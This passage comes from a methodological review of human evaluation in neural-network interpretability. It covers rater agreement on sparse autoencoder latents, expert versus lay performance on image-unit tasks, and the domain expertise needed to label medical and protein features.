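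Two of the authors, both experienced with SAEs, rated the agent's descriptions of 40 latents from the language model Gemma 2 2B. Working separately and without seeing the agent's own scores, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the input description fit, how well the output description fit and how plausible the connection was. On plausibility, quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.841, the rank correlation was 0.865, and their scores were within one point of each other for 37 of the 40 latents. When a score of 4 or more counted as a pass, kappa for their pass decisions was 0.826. The published statistics do not cover input fit and output fit, which are closer to what raters judge in most feature studies.

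These are good figures for a narrow task. Both raters read the same sentence and judged whether the evidence supported it. Their agreement doesn't show that either would have written that sentence, or that the two would have written similar ones. They were also colleagues evaluating their own system, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

The same two people agreed much less when they had to say what kind of connection it was. They chose between "Equivalent" (the latent promotes the same idea that activates it), "Shift" (it promotes a different but related idea) and "Break" (there is no coherent relation). They agreed on 28 of the 40 latents (kappa = 0.576).

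Agreement of 70.0% and a kappa of 0.576 imply a chance agreement of 0.29. Two raters who use three labels at the same rates as each other can't have a chance agreement below 0.33, so these two must have favoured different labels. They disagreed on only 12 latents, so to produce this difference, the same rater must have chosen a particular label, and the other rejected it, in all or nearly all of those cases. That rater used the label for about half the latents, and the other used it for about a fifth.

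The raters disagreed because they drew the boundary between two categories in different places, not because they were careless, and more practice with the evidence might not have changed that. This affects one of the study's main results, that 70.7% of latents with reliable input and output descriptions are not Equivalent. A language model assigned the labels behind that percentage, but it used the same three categories. If the raters disagreed about the boundary of "Equivalent", the percentage could change by almost 30 points depending on which rater's labels the model's were closer to.

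### Guessing what the model will do

In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) used many more raters on far fewer items. They compared entries in a codebook with clusters from an earlier method. A codebook is a learned list of vectors, and each word's activations are matched to a single entry in it, whereas an SAE represents them as a sum of several vectors.

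Garg and colleagues showed 14 annotators word clouds for 19 sentences from film reviews. The sentences included similar numbers of positive and negative reviews that the model had classified correctly and incorrectly. For each sentence, the researchers found the word that most influenced the model's answer and drew a cloud of the other words in the same unit. The annotators saw only the cloud, guessed whether the model had called the review positive or negative, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

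| | Codebook entries | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.864 | 0.59 |
| Average confidence | 8.44 | 5.98 |
| Guesses that matched the model | 78.2% | 54.1% |

Because the model's actual answer is known, this study can test whether agreement between annotators indicates accuracy, and for clusters it indicated almost nothing. If the guesses were split about evenly between positive and negative, a kappa of 0.59 means that two annotators gave the same answer about 80% of the time, but their answers matched the model's barely more often than chance. Most people interpreted the clouds in much the same way, but their interpretation had little to do with the model's decision.

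The codebook entries did better, but the annotators' mistakes were not independent. If each person had mislabeled a random 22% of the clouds, pairs would have agreed about 66% of the time. A kappa of 0.864 corresponds to about 93% agreement, so the errors must have been concentrated on around four of the 19 clouds, where nearly everyone gave the same wrong answer. Adding more annotators would have increased confidence in those answers without correcting them. Nineteen clouds are too few to estimate either percentage precisely, and people can agree much more easily on "positive" or "negative" than on the theme of an unfamiliar latent.

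### Naming the pattern

Dalvi and colleagues asked annotators to label each cluster they judged meaningful, with labels such as "ice hockey" within "sport" within "entertainment". The appendix gives agreement on meaningfulness and merging but not on the labels. A figure for label agreement would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the annotators worked in rounds and started each round with the list of labels from earlier ones. Seeing that list may have led them to choose the same labels.

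Some clusters also had several correct labels. One example in the paper is a cluster of first names of footballers in the German team, all at the start of a sentence. It has four labels in the paper's scheme: German origin, football, first names and first word of a sentence. If two people could each give only one label, they could choose different correct ones and be counted as disagreeing.

Researchers can settle choices like this in advance through their instructions. Dalvi and colleagues told their annotators to look first for a shared meaning, then shared grammar, then anything else. Of the 174 labels in the final list, 152 describe meaning and one describes syntax. Such an instruction should raise agreement because it tells everyone which of several true descriptions to prefer, but it would raise agreement just as much if BERT had grouped the words by grammar instead of meaning.

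People seem to favor topics over grammatical patterns even when no one tells them to. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked raters to write descriptions of latents and neurons from Pythia-70M, a small language model. The raters saw the tokens that activated the unit most strongly, the output words that changed most when the researchers switched the unit off, and passages with the active tokens shaded. The researchers noticed that raters often described a topic, such as "text about politics", and missed a grammatical pattern, such as "plural nouns". They did not publish a comparison of different raters' descriptions of the same unit. If all the raters had missed the grammar in the same way, such a comparison would have shown high agreement.

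One method for comparing written descriptions has so far been used on language models rather than people. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) took the labels that three language models wrote for 16,384 SAE latents and treated the models as if they were human coders. Their program splits each label into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and scores how far the groups draw on all three models. The score reaches 1 when every phrase has a counterpart in both of the other labels. Kim and colleagues warn that models may agree because they share a bias, so they also check how well each label predicts activations. The scoring would also work on labels written by people, who may share biases too.

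### One label for 101 features

Even when raters agree perfectly on a label, it may not identify a single feature, because several features can share it. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed labels that the *Sparse Feature Circuits* team had written for its own latents, not the raters' descriptions. McCann counted 722 labelled latents from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, although the totals given for the two models add up to 747. There were only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of latents shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" described 101 latents in 18 different places in the two networks.

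McCann also expressed the overlap in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Identifying one of 722 latents takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The label supplies 6.65 bits on average, and the remaining 2.85 are equivalent to a choice among about seven latents.

The collection exaggerates the problem in one respect. The team was studying how language models make verbs agree with their subjects, and latents chosen for that purpose will include many that respond to plural nouns. A random sample would have more varied labels. But McCann counted two labels as the same only if the wording was identical. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" together cover 41 latents and count as three labels, though they probably mean the same thing.

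Some of the label sharing may be harmless. McCann accepts that if a network represents plural nouns at several layers, the same label is right for each of those latents. But the team's notes show that at least some of the 101 latents differed in ways the label left out. Notes on latents called "plural nouns" mention algebra, scientific writing, multiple languages, and nouns that are the object of a preposition. In the whole collection, 70 latents have a note, and 39 of the notes contain a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". The labels average three words, which was often too few to include everything the labeler had noticed.

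This matters for any study that measures agreement by comparing labels. If two raters both wrote "plural nouns" for all 101 latents, they would agree perfectly, even if each rater had seen a different latent under the same number. The usual correction for chance, a baseline of randomly shuffled pairs, would barely lower their score, because two latents drawn at random from McCann's collection share a label only about 3% of the time. The baseline would need to pair latents that resemble each other.

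McCann proposes a test along these lines for labels that language models write. The tester pairs each latent with others that are active on much the same text, then looks for passages that activate only one latent in the pair. A judge who knows only the label picks the passage that fits it better. A label that fits both latents equally well will score about 50%, however accurately it describes either of them. McCann reports no results from this test, which human raters could also take.

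Dalvi and colleagues found two neighbouring clusters of decimal numbers in BERT, one of percentages and the other of sums of money. Two raters who labelled both clusters "decimal numbers" would agree with each other and be right about each cluster, but they would miss the difference between them.

### Is it easier to agree that there is a pattern than to agree what it is?

| Study | Unit | Raters | Items | Judgment | Agreement |
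|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Word clusters | 3 | 279 | Is it meaningful? | 91.7%, kappa 0.61* |
| Dalvi and colleagues | Pairs of word clusters | 3 | 187 | Can they merge? | 82.1%, kappa 0.64* |
| Paulo and Belrose | SAE latents | 2 | 40 | Which snippet is the intruder? | correlation 0.87 |
| *From Input to Output* | SAE latents | 2 | 40 | Is this connection plausible? | 92.5%, kappa 0.83 |
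| *From Input to Output* | SAE latents | 2 | 40 | What kind of connection is it? | 70.0%, kappa 0.58 |
| Garg and colleagues | Codebook entries | 14 | 19 | What did the model answer? | kappa 0.86 |
| Garg and colleagues | Word clusters | 14 | 19 | What did the model answer? | kappa 0.59 |

\* Agreement with a consolidated answer, not between raters.

Raters probably agree less about a feature's label than about whether it passes, but the evidence is thin. The best comparison is in *From Input to Output*, where two people made both judgments on the same 40 latents. They agreed on 37 of the pass-or-fail decisions and on 28 of the labels for the kind of connection. Having three options instead of two explains some of the drop, but kappa, which adjusts for this, still falls from 0.83 to 0.58. With only 40 latents, the 95% intervals are wide and overlap, at roughly 0.64 to 1 for the pass decision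 and 0.38 to 0.78 for the label. Choosing among three prepared categories is also very different from naming a feature.

Dalvi and colleagues' data are mixed on whether deciding if a cluster is meaningful is easier than deciding if two clusters could merge. Percent agreement was clearly higher for the first question, but kappa was about the same for both.

Comparing kappas across studies is even riskier, because kappa also depends on the mix of items. Raters agreed 91.7% of the time on whether BERT clusters were meaningful and 92.5% of the time on whether SAE interpretations were plausible, yet the kappas were 0.61 and 0.83. Most of the BERT clusters were meaningful, while failures were common in the SAE sample. If the SAE raters had agreed just as often on a sample as lopsided as the BERT one, their kappa would have been about 0.65, so the choice of items accounts for nearly all of the difference.

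A direct answer would require the same raters to say whether each unit shows a pattern and then write a label without help. A judge would then match those labels against others from similar features. The annotators in the BERT study came close, since they answered yes or no and then wrote a name, but the published agreement covers only the yes-or-no answers.

### When nobody measures agreement

Nine of the studies from 2022 to 2026 discussed so far used human ratings of network units and described how they used them. Four report a figure for agreement, though the one from Dalvi and colleagues measures agreement with a consolidated answer. The nine are not a random sample of the literature, but the other five show the usual ways that studies fail to report a figure.

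In 2023 Bricken and colleagues used a single rater, so agreement could not be measured. Marks and colleagues had several raters score each kind of unit from 0 to 100, but published only the average scores, not the number of raters. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6, randomly chosen latents 52.8, and the 30 latents with the most influence on a classifier that sorted biographies by profession 81.5. The 20-point gap between randomly chosen neurons and latents could hold even if individual raters disagreed a good deal.

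An average score of 52.8 doesn't show how raters judged any one latent. The average could be the same whether every rater found most latents moderately clear, all the raters agreed that half were obvious and the other half hopeless, or they disagreed about nearly all of them. Which of these is true matters a lot to anyone relying on one person's reading of one latent.

The raters were also less varied than the word "crowdworkers" suggests. Marks and colleagues recruited them from the Slack channel of ARENA, an AI alignment training programme whose members are machine learning researchers, and acknowledge that a random sample of people would probably have given more varied ratings.

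Averaging raters' predictions before reporting results also hides how much the raters differed. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of SAE features in a medical search system, had five medical experts predict activations and reports the accuracy of their averaged predictions, which is generally higher than a typical individual's.

The remaining two studies measured agreement between people and a language model to test whether the model could take over the rating. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) compares human judgments of 100 features with GPT-4o's. People and the model placed almost the same share of features in each of three categories, "Low", "High" and "Undiscernible", and the paper treats this as strong agreement. But matching shares don't show agreement on individual features, since two raters could each call half the features "High" without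 choosing any of the same ones. The paper also compares the scores feature by feature, which is better evidence, and finds that most differ by less than 2 points.

In the other study, *C²R*, scores based on the three annotators' predictions for 30 SAE latents correlated at 0.74 with scores based on GPT-5-mini's predictions. That correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how well the annotators' scores correlated with each other. GPT-5-mini would be a poor substitute for a person if two annotators' scores typically correlated at 0.95, but as good a substitute as another annotator if they correlated at only 0.70.

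Models have sometimes agreed with human raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other. In *From Input to Output*, the automated pass decisions matched one rater on 38 latents and the other on 37, and the raters matched each other on 37. In Paulo and Belrose's study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the 40 latents correlated at 0.86 with one person's, almost as high as the 0.87 between the two people, but at only 0.69 with the other's. If only one of those people had done the rating, the model would have seemed either nearly as good as a second human or clearly worse, depending on which person it was.

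## Do machine learning experts read features better than lay raters?

Raters may differ because some know more about neural networks than others. On image networks, machine learning experts did about as well as lay people in one experiment and better in two others, by at most nine percentage points. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for language-model features, although researchers do much of the rating there. The two best-controlled experiments date from 2020 and 2021, before sparse autoencoders became the usual tool. Both asked people to choose between two pictures, which is very different from writing a label.

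### Choosing the image that activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested units in Inception V1, a convolutional neural network (CNN) that sorts photographs into categories. Each unit in a CNN applies the same calculation at every position in the image, and the researchers averaged the results over all positions to get the unit's activation.

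In the fullest version of the task, participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least. They had to choose which of two new photographs also activated the unit strongly. Random guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were either natural photographs or synthetic images from feature visualization, a method that adjusts an image's pixels to maximize the unit's activation.

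| Experiment | Participants | Reference images | Correct with natural | Correct with synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 experts | 9 strongest, 9 weakest | 92% | 82% |
| Second | 10 experts, 13 lay people | 9 strongest, 9 weakest | 91% | 72% |
| Second | 10 experts, 13 lay people | 1 strongest | 73% | 64% |

Borowski and colleagues expected the experts in the second experiment to do better, but found no significant difference between the groups (F(1, 21) = 0.6, p = .44). If experts and lay people were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up 44% of the time. Both groups did better with natural images, and the benefit did not differ significantly between them.

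In this study, an "expert" was anyone who was familiar with CNNs or had worked with them. Most of the experts also knew about feature visualization, but they didn't need to have ever tried to work out what a unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues split the experts into those who knew only CNNs, those who had heard or read about feature visualization, and those who had used it. With synthetic images, accuracy fell with experience in the first experiment and rose with it in the second, but both trends are weak evidence because some of these subgroups contained only one person.

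The lay participants also had help that people who label features rarely get. The first author explained the task to each of them in person, describing strongly activating images as the "favorite images" of a computer program. The screen showed the right answer after every choice. Participants said this feedback helped them learn new strategies, so it may have closed an initial gap between them and the experts.

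Participants also rated, from −100 to +100, how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation of natural images that activated the same unit. Although the three units came from a published selection of especially interpretable ones, ratings varied enormously between people and averaged near neutral. After the second experiment, ratings had risen significantly for only one of the three units. Participants could therefore use synthetic images to choose correctly 72% to 82% of the time, even though they disagreed about whether such images made sense. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer. Asking raters only how clear a unit seems could badly underestimate what they can predict about it.

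### How much can 23 people show?

A non-significant result from 23 people could mean that experts have no advantage or that the experiment was too small to detect one. With groups of 10 and 13, the gap would have to be about 1.2 times the standard deviation of scores within a group for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Participants' scores probably did not vary much. Each participant made 160 main choices, so chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation was 4 or 5 points, the experiment could reliably detect a gap of 5 or 6 points between experts and lay raters but would usually miss a gap of 3. On the same assumption, the published F value corresponds to an observed gap of 1 or 2 points, with a 95% interval that extends to about 6.

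The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large difference on this task, but not against a small one. To show that the groups were equal, the researchers would have had to choose a margin in advance and show that the whole interval fell inside it. With a margin of 3 points and a standard deviation of 5, that would take roughly 50 people in each group.

Borowski and colleagues concluded that people do not need extensive experience with CNNs to do well, and that future studies might use larger groups of lay people, as their next study did.

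### Two authors against 250 crowdworkers

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder task on 18 units from the same network. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square patch hiding a different part, and chose the copy that still activated the unit more. One patch was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. To answer reliably, participants had to know which part of the photograph activated the unit.

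Crowdworkers chose correctly 66% to 67% of the time when they had reference images, whether these were natural, synthetic, a mixture of the two, or photographs with everything blurred except the most important region. They were right 60% of the time without reference images.

In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, the two first authors completed every trial in all five conditions and did only 1 to 6% better than the crowdworkers. The team treats their scores as an upper bound on human performance, because the two had designed the task and were certainly trying. They also saw the same images several times and had marked the main object in each photograph before they began, so their advantage combines expertise with practice and motivation. They are also only two people, and may not be typical of experts.

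The crowdworkers weren't typical lay people either. Zimmermann and colleagues set five checks before collecting the data:

- Participants had to get a block of four practice trials entirely right within five attempts. This check did not apply to people with no reference images, whose practice trials had no obvious answer.
- They had to answer at least two of three very easy "catch" trials correctly.
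- They could not choose the image on the same side every time.
- They had to spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions, or 15 if they had no reference images.
- They had to take between 90 seconds and 15 minutes over the whole experiment, with a lower minimum of 40 seconds if they had no reference images.

Crowdworkers who failed a check were replaced, so it took 323 people to fill 250 places. The authors therefore did slightly better than lay people who had shown that they were paying attention and, in most conditions, that they understood the task. Unfiltered crowdworkers might have done much worse.

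Expertise may also have made little difference because the reference images helped so little. Zimmermann and colleagues tested simple rules that ignore the unit. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible was right 63% of the time, even though about a third of the photographs had no clear main object and the researchers had to flip a coin for those. Choosing the copy whose patch covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky, was also right 63% of the time. Crowdworkers who had studied nine images of what the unit responds to did only about 4 percentage points better than these rules.

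Agreement between participants was low. Cohen's kappa, averaged over pairs of people, reached at most about 0.40, which is roughly 70% agreement when each answer is correct half the time. We would expect about this much agreement if everyone recognised the answer in the same third of the trials and guessed in the rest, which would give 67% accuracy and a kappa of 0.33. Some of the agreement may have been unrelated to the unit. Of all the simple rules, the one that best matched people's choices used a model of where people look in a picture to choose the copy with the less eye-catching part hidden. Accuracy for one unit was clearly below chance, so people must have shared a mistaken idea of what mattered.

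Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the original choice between two photographs with 260 crowdworkers, to check that natural images were still more helpful than synthetic ones. They were, with accuracy of 84% for natural references and 65% for synthetic ones, compared with 92% and 82% for the ten experts in the laboratory. The crowdworkers' lower scores may partly reflect their lack of expertise, but they also did the task online and had much less practice. Comparing experiments can't isolate the effect of expertise, because accuracy with synthetic images also fell by 10 points between the two laboratory experiments, which used partly different units.

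### A larger comparison finds a gap

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tested 36 machine learning experts and 37 people with no particular knowledge of computer vision, all unpaid volunteers. The units were "concepts", which are directions in an image network's activations. This makes them more like SAE latents than Inception's units are. Fel and colleagues found the concepts by splitting the network's activations for many image crops into a small number of recurring parts. For the category "chain saw", the concepts included the engine, the blade and the jeans of the person holding it. The method can also divide a concept into narrower ones.

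In one task, participants saw five crops from the same category and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. In the other, they saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose the group that seemed to suit it better.

| Task | Experts | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder among crops of a concept | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the intruder among crops of a sub-concept | 74.8% | 67.0% |
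| Preferred the sub-concept for a crop | 76.1% | 75.0% |

Experts were about 8 or 9 points better than lay raters at finding the intruder, a task with a right answer. Experts and lay raters had almost identical results on the second task, which measures a preference because the crop belongs to both groups of images.

Fel and colleagues tested whether sub-concepts were clearer than concepts, but did not test whether the difference between experts and lay people was significant. That 9-point gap would be statistically significant if the standard deviation of individual scores was below about 20 points, which is plausible but depends on how many questions each person answered. Motivation could also explain some of the gap, because experts who volunteer for a study in their own field may try harder. Still, this comparison includes more than three times as many people as the one by Borowski and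 colleagues, and it suggests that experts are moderately better at noticing which image does not belong.

### Who rates language-model features?

Research on explaining image networks has mostly tested lay people. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews experiments with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's decision. At least 61.8% of the studies used lay people and only 5.9% used AI experts. Most of the pictures were of things anyone can recognise.

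Studies of language-model features often use machine learning researchers as raters rather than lay people. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors together inspected 30 latents from each SAE. Authors also served as annotators in the human evaluation for *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), and Marks and colleagues used machine learning researchers as raters. None of these studies had lay raters, so they could not show what expertise contributed.

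Using more raters doesn't help if each rates different features. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five people rated 150 latents from one language model and seven rated 192 from another, which works out to one rater per latent. The raters didn't know which type of SAE each latent came from. This design is efficient for comparing two types of SAE, but it can't show whether a rater who gave high scores was lenient or had unusually clear latents. Even if the panel had included a novice, nobody could have told whether the novice read a latent differently from the other raters.

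Two studies from 2026 each recruited three annotators for text latents. In *C²R*, the annotators wrote labels and predicted activations. In *SAEExplainer*, they read a label for each of 50 latents and chose which of two texts with similar meanings activated the latent. With the best labelling method, they were right for 43.67 latents on average, or 87%. Neither study was designed to compare people with different training.

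A test of expertise on text latents would not be difficult to run. It could use the two texts from the *SAEExplainer* task instead of the two photographs, and top-activating examples instead of the label. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a study with about 63 experts and 63 lay people would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap between the groups.

### From choosing an image to writing a label

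Even a perfect result from the image experiments would be only indirect evidence about labels, because a person can often choose the right image without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, some participants in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment worked by elimination. If one of the two photographs looked like the weakly activating references, they chose the other.

The photographs also came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range. Out of 50,000 photographs, the weak one was among the 20 that activated the unit least, and the strong one among the 110 that activated it most. A good label also has to cover the cases in between. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), a study of SAE latents in a language model, used a task closer to this. Five raters saw examples from a latent's whole activation range, decided whether it mostly had one meaning, and wrote a short explanation where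 they could.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that writing a label was easier than predicting activations for two latents in an image network. They showed 21 people five images that strongly activated each latent, with scores for each part of the image, and asked for a description. The participants then looked at ten more images, each divided into 16 squares, and predicted whether the activation in each square was low, medium or high.

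Most people correctly named the latents as "branches" and "water". Their predictions were much less reliable, and their average correlation with the real activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. For water, the standard deviation between people was 0.31, so some people predicted very well and others barely at all, even though they had described the latent in much the same way. These figures exclude five people whose descriptions were missing or too vague, so they leave out some of the weakest raters.

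The most useful difference between participants may have been how specific their descriptions were. Seven of the 16 remaining people recognised all or nearly all the images in which the latent was not active at all, and they had written more detailed descriptions than the others. People don't need machine learning training to describe branches or water in detail. But these two latents were among the most strongly activating in the dictionary, and both responded to everyday things, whereas many text latents respond to things that have no everyday name.

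### How experience could help or mislead

A language model's input contains fragments that most readers never think about. One latent in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has "don" and "doesn" at the top of its token list. Someone who knows how language models divide text will recognise these as "don't" and "doesn't" cut off before the apostrophe, but other readers might take "don" for a name. Another latent in the same paper responds to code punctuation such as "();", which may look like a typing error to someone who has never programmed.

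Experience also helps raters use the information shown alongside a latent's examples. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, two authors rated latents by looking at the 20 strongest examples, the output words that each latent made more likely, and the earlier tokens that contributed most to its activation. A lay rater would need training to use the last two. A person who has read hundreds of latents also knows which kinds are common and can check for them.

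That knowledge can make a rater stop looking too soon. In the list for the "don" and "doesn" latent, "don" appears 24 times, "doesn" 22, a comma 20, a dash 14 and "number" 11. An experienced rater might write "negative contractions", but that label covers only 46 of the 91 occurrences. A novice who wrote "no clear pattern" might be more accurate.

Raters can form expectations very quickly. One of Chiaburu and colleagues' participants described the water latent in a sentence beginning "Again the model seems to pay attention at the animal's surroundings". This participant seems to have formed a theory from the branches latent and applied it to the next one. The description fits water, but it would also fit grass, sky and branches. A researcher who has seen thousands of latents has many more theories to apply.

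The direct evidence that expertise creates such expectations is weak. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reports a case study in which people with a technical background differed from others in how confident they felt about an AI system's explanations and how understandable they found them. It did not test whether either group was more accurate. The raters for *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* thought they had probably been overconfident about latents with several meanings and had missed abstract ones.

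Shared training may affect agreement more than accuracy. If Marks and colleagues are right that a random sample of people would have given more varied ratings, studies that use only researchers will find higher agreement than studies of a mixed group, whether or not the researchers are more accurate. Their raters had machine learning experience but still overlooked grammatical patterns that a linguist without it might have noticed.

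## When does judging a feature take subject-matter knowledge?

Machine learning experts did at most moderately better than lay people on image units, but most of those units responded to things anyone can recognise. Models trained on medical or biological data have features that respond to drugs, tissue patterns and parts of proteins. A rater who doesn't know the subject may miss the pattern, or notice only part of it and give the feature a label that is too broad.

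### One family of drugs, two errors

*Explanations that Transfer*, a November 2026 study of medical search, uses an SAE whose latents respond to whole passages rather than single tokens. One latent is labelled "retinoids", a family of drugs related to vitamin A. It is active on a passage about blood tests for acne patients who take isotretinoin, and on another about acitretin for harlequin ichthyosis, a severe skin disorder present from birth. Both drugs are retinoids, but the acne passage never uses that word. Suppose the latent is also active on a passage about tretinoin, a retinoid that doctors use against one type of leukaemia.

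A rater who doesn't recognise the drug names sees three passages about acne, leukaemia and a rare disorder of newborns, and may well write "no pattern". Without the leukaemia passage, the same rater would probably write "treatments for skin disease". That label fits the other two passages, but anyone using it would wrongly expect the latent to be active on passages about steroid creams.

Labels that are too broad are hard to catch because they correctly describe most of the passages that activate the latent. The error becomes visible when a neighbouring latent fits the label better. For example, the same SAE has one latent for "kidney stones" and another for "kidney disease". On a passage about urolithiasis, the medical term for stones in the kidneys or urinary tract, the kidney-stones latent has an activation of 0.486 and the kidney-disease latent 0.078. A rater who doesn't know the term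 might label the first latent "kidney disease", even though the actual kidney-disease latent is barely active on the passage.

Features in protein models are even harder for lay raters to judge, because a protein sequence is a string of letters that stand for amino acids. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a latent that responds to the amino acid histidine, but only in the HRD motif of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. A rater who could decode the letters but had never heard of kinases would label the latent "histidine", which is too broad.

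Filtering can also easily discard latents like this one before anyone looks at them. The Boltz-1 paper tests a filter that keeps latents which reappear when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start. With the filter, a language model has to evaluate about 4.4 times fewer latents for each interpretable one found. However, the filter misses nearly half of the interpretable latents and tends to drop those that respond to an amino acid only in a particular context. Of the five latents that marked functional sites in proteins, it dropped four, including the one for the HRD histidine.

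### Five clinicians and 30 latents

In *Explanations that Transfer*, five clinicians independently read descriptions of 30 latents, each paired with one passage, and rated whether the latent would be active on that passage, from 1 ("Definitely not") to 4 ("Definitely yes"). Half the passages activated their latent. The clinicians work with Doctolib, the health-technology company that ran the study.

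The average of the five ratings correlated at 0.81 with the true activations and was correct for 27 of the 30 passages. That is 90% accuracy, but with so few passages, the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 97%.

These latents were also unusually clear, because the researchers drew the 30 at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. In the study's main SAE, 2,379 latents had enough examples to score, so if the clinicians rated latents from that SAE, the 60 were the top 2.5%. The scores probably came from the study's automated test, in which MedGemma, a medical language model from Google, predicted activations from the same kind of description. In that case, the clinicians saw only latents for which MedGemma had already done the task well. The result is weak evidence of how a clinician would do with a typical latent.

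The study does not report how far the five clinicians agreed with each other, and the average can't tell us. If all five were equally skilled, the correlation R between their average rating and the truth is

R = r√(5 / (1 + 4ρ))

where r is the correlation between one clinician's ratings and the truth, and ρ is the correlation between two clinicians' ratings. If all five gave identical ratings, each would have scored 0.81 alone. If their mistakes were unrelated, each would have scored only about 0.53, and any two of them would have correlated at about 0.28. The published result fits either case, or anything in between.

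All three errors were misses, meaning the averaged ratings indicated that a latent was silent when it was active. This is possibly because the study counted a latent as active if it was among the 20 strongest on a passage, which includes latents for minor themes. MedGemma also had trouble with these. On text from the SAE's training collection, it gave an average probability of 0.45 to a passage's five strongest latents, but only 0.21 to those ranked 16th to 20th. Medical knowledge may not help much when a passage barely touches on the latent's theme.

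It is also unclear how much medical knowledge the task required. MedGemma wrote the descriptions under instructions to use plain language, such as "heart attack" instead of "MI", so a lay rater could have understood them. A lay rater would have struggled to match a passage that said "isotretinoin" to a description that said "retinoids". But if the researchers chose the inactive passages at random from a collection covering ten medical disciplines, most would have been about unrelated topics, and a lay rater could have rejected many of them.

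### Who supplies the expertise in other studies?

*CytoSAE* (Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE on a model of blood-cell images. One cytomorphologist (a specialist in the appearance of cells) with about 15 years of experience judged whether each of 50 latents represented a meaningful concept. The paper reports that this review confirmed various relevant features, but not how many of the 50 passed.

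Dasdelen and colleagues then picked the 100 latents whose activity differed most between two genetic subtypes of leukaemia, 50 for each subtype. People they call "experts" judged whether each latent showed a feature of the disease that a cytomorphologist would recognise, and accepted 32 of the 50 for one subtype and 10 of the 50 for the other. Dasdelen and colleagues don't report how many experts there were or whether they worked separately.

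These specialists rejected 58 latents, so they did not approve of everything, but the rejected latents were not necessarily meaningless. Specialists too can miss a real pattern if their field has not described it, such as a difference between the diseases that cytomorphologists have not learned to look for.

Pathologists have also supplied labels without rating any latents. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) used prostate-tissue images on which three pathologists had each outlined patterns such as "cribriform glands", which look like sieves. They trained an SAE further so that groups of its latents matched the outlines. This named 69 of the 2,048 latents without asking anyone what a latent's top-activating examples had in common.

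Some of the names fit better than others. On images held out from this training, all 16 latents named after well-formed glands were more closely associated with that pattern than with any other. This was true of only 3 of the 12 latents named after solid groups of tumour cells, and of 1 of the 5 named after comedonecrosis, in which cells die inside a tumour gland. Zafeiriou and colleagues named no latents after three of the nine patterns, because two or more pathologists had too rarely marked them in the same place.

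In *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026), six pathologists reviewed, blinded, tissue images that the researchers had altered with the help of SAE latents. The pathologists did not judge the latents themselves. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) analysed latents from another prostate-tissue model and left evaluation by expert pathologists to future work.

In radiology, language models have often replaced the specialist. *Med-SegLens* (2026) labelled latents from brain-scan models automatically. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) used one version of MedGemma to describe 100 latents from each of two image models. A separate run of MedGemma then had to pick the right description out of five. It picked correctly for 83 latents from one image model and 70 from the other, against 20 expected by chance.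 The wrong descriptions came from other latents chosen at random, so a broad description could be picked just for naming the right part of the body. Wesp and colleagues call evaluation by experts "a key next step".

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label 16,299 latents from MAIRA-2, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. MAIRA-2 takes in X-rays and text, but they gave GPT-4o only the text because earlier work had questioned how reliably it could interpret X-rays. If a latent responded to something visible in an X-ray but not mentioned in the text, GPT-4o could easily have found no pattern.

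Bouzid and colleagues also found that the labels tended to be too broad. When another run of the language model used them to predict activations, it found most of the passages on which a latent was active but wrongly included many others. Only 288 latents, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75 on a measure that accounts for both missed and wrongly included passages. Seventeen latents shared the label "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", which could describe a large share of follow-up reports. A radiologist might have found narrower labels for some latents, but others may have no clear meaning.

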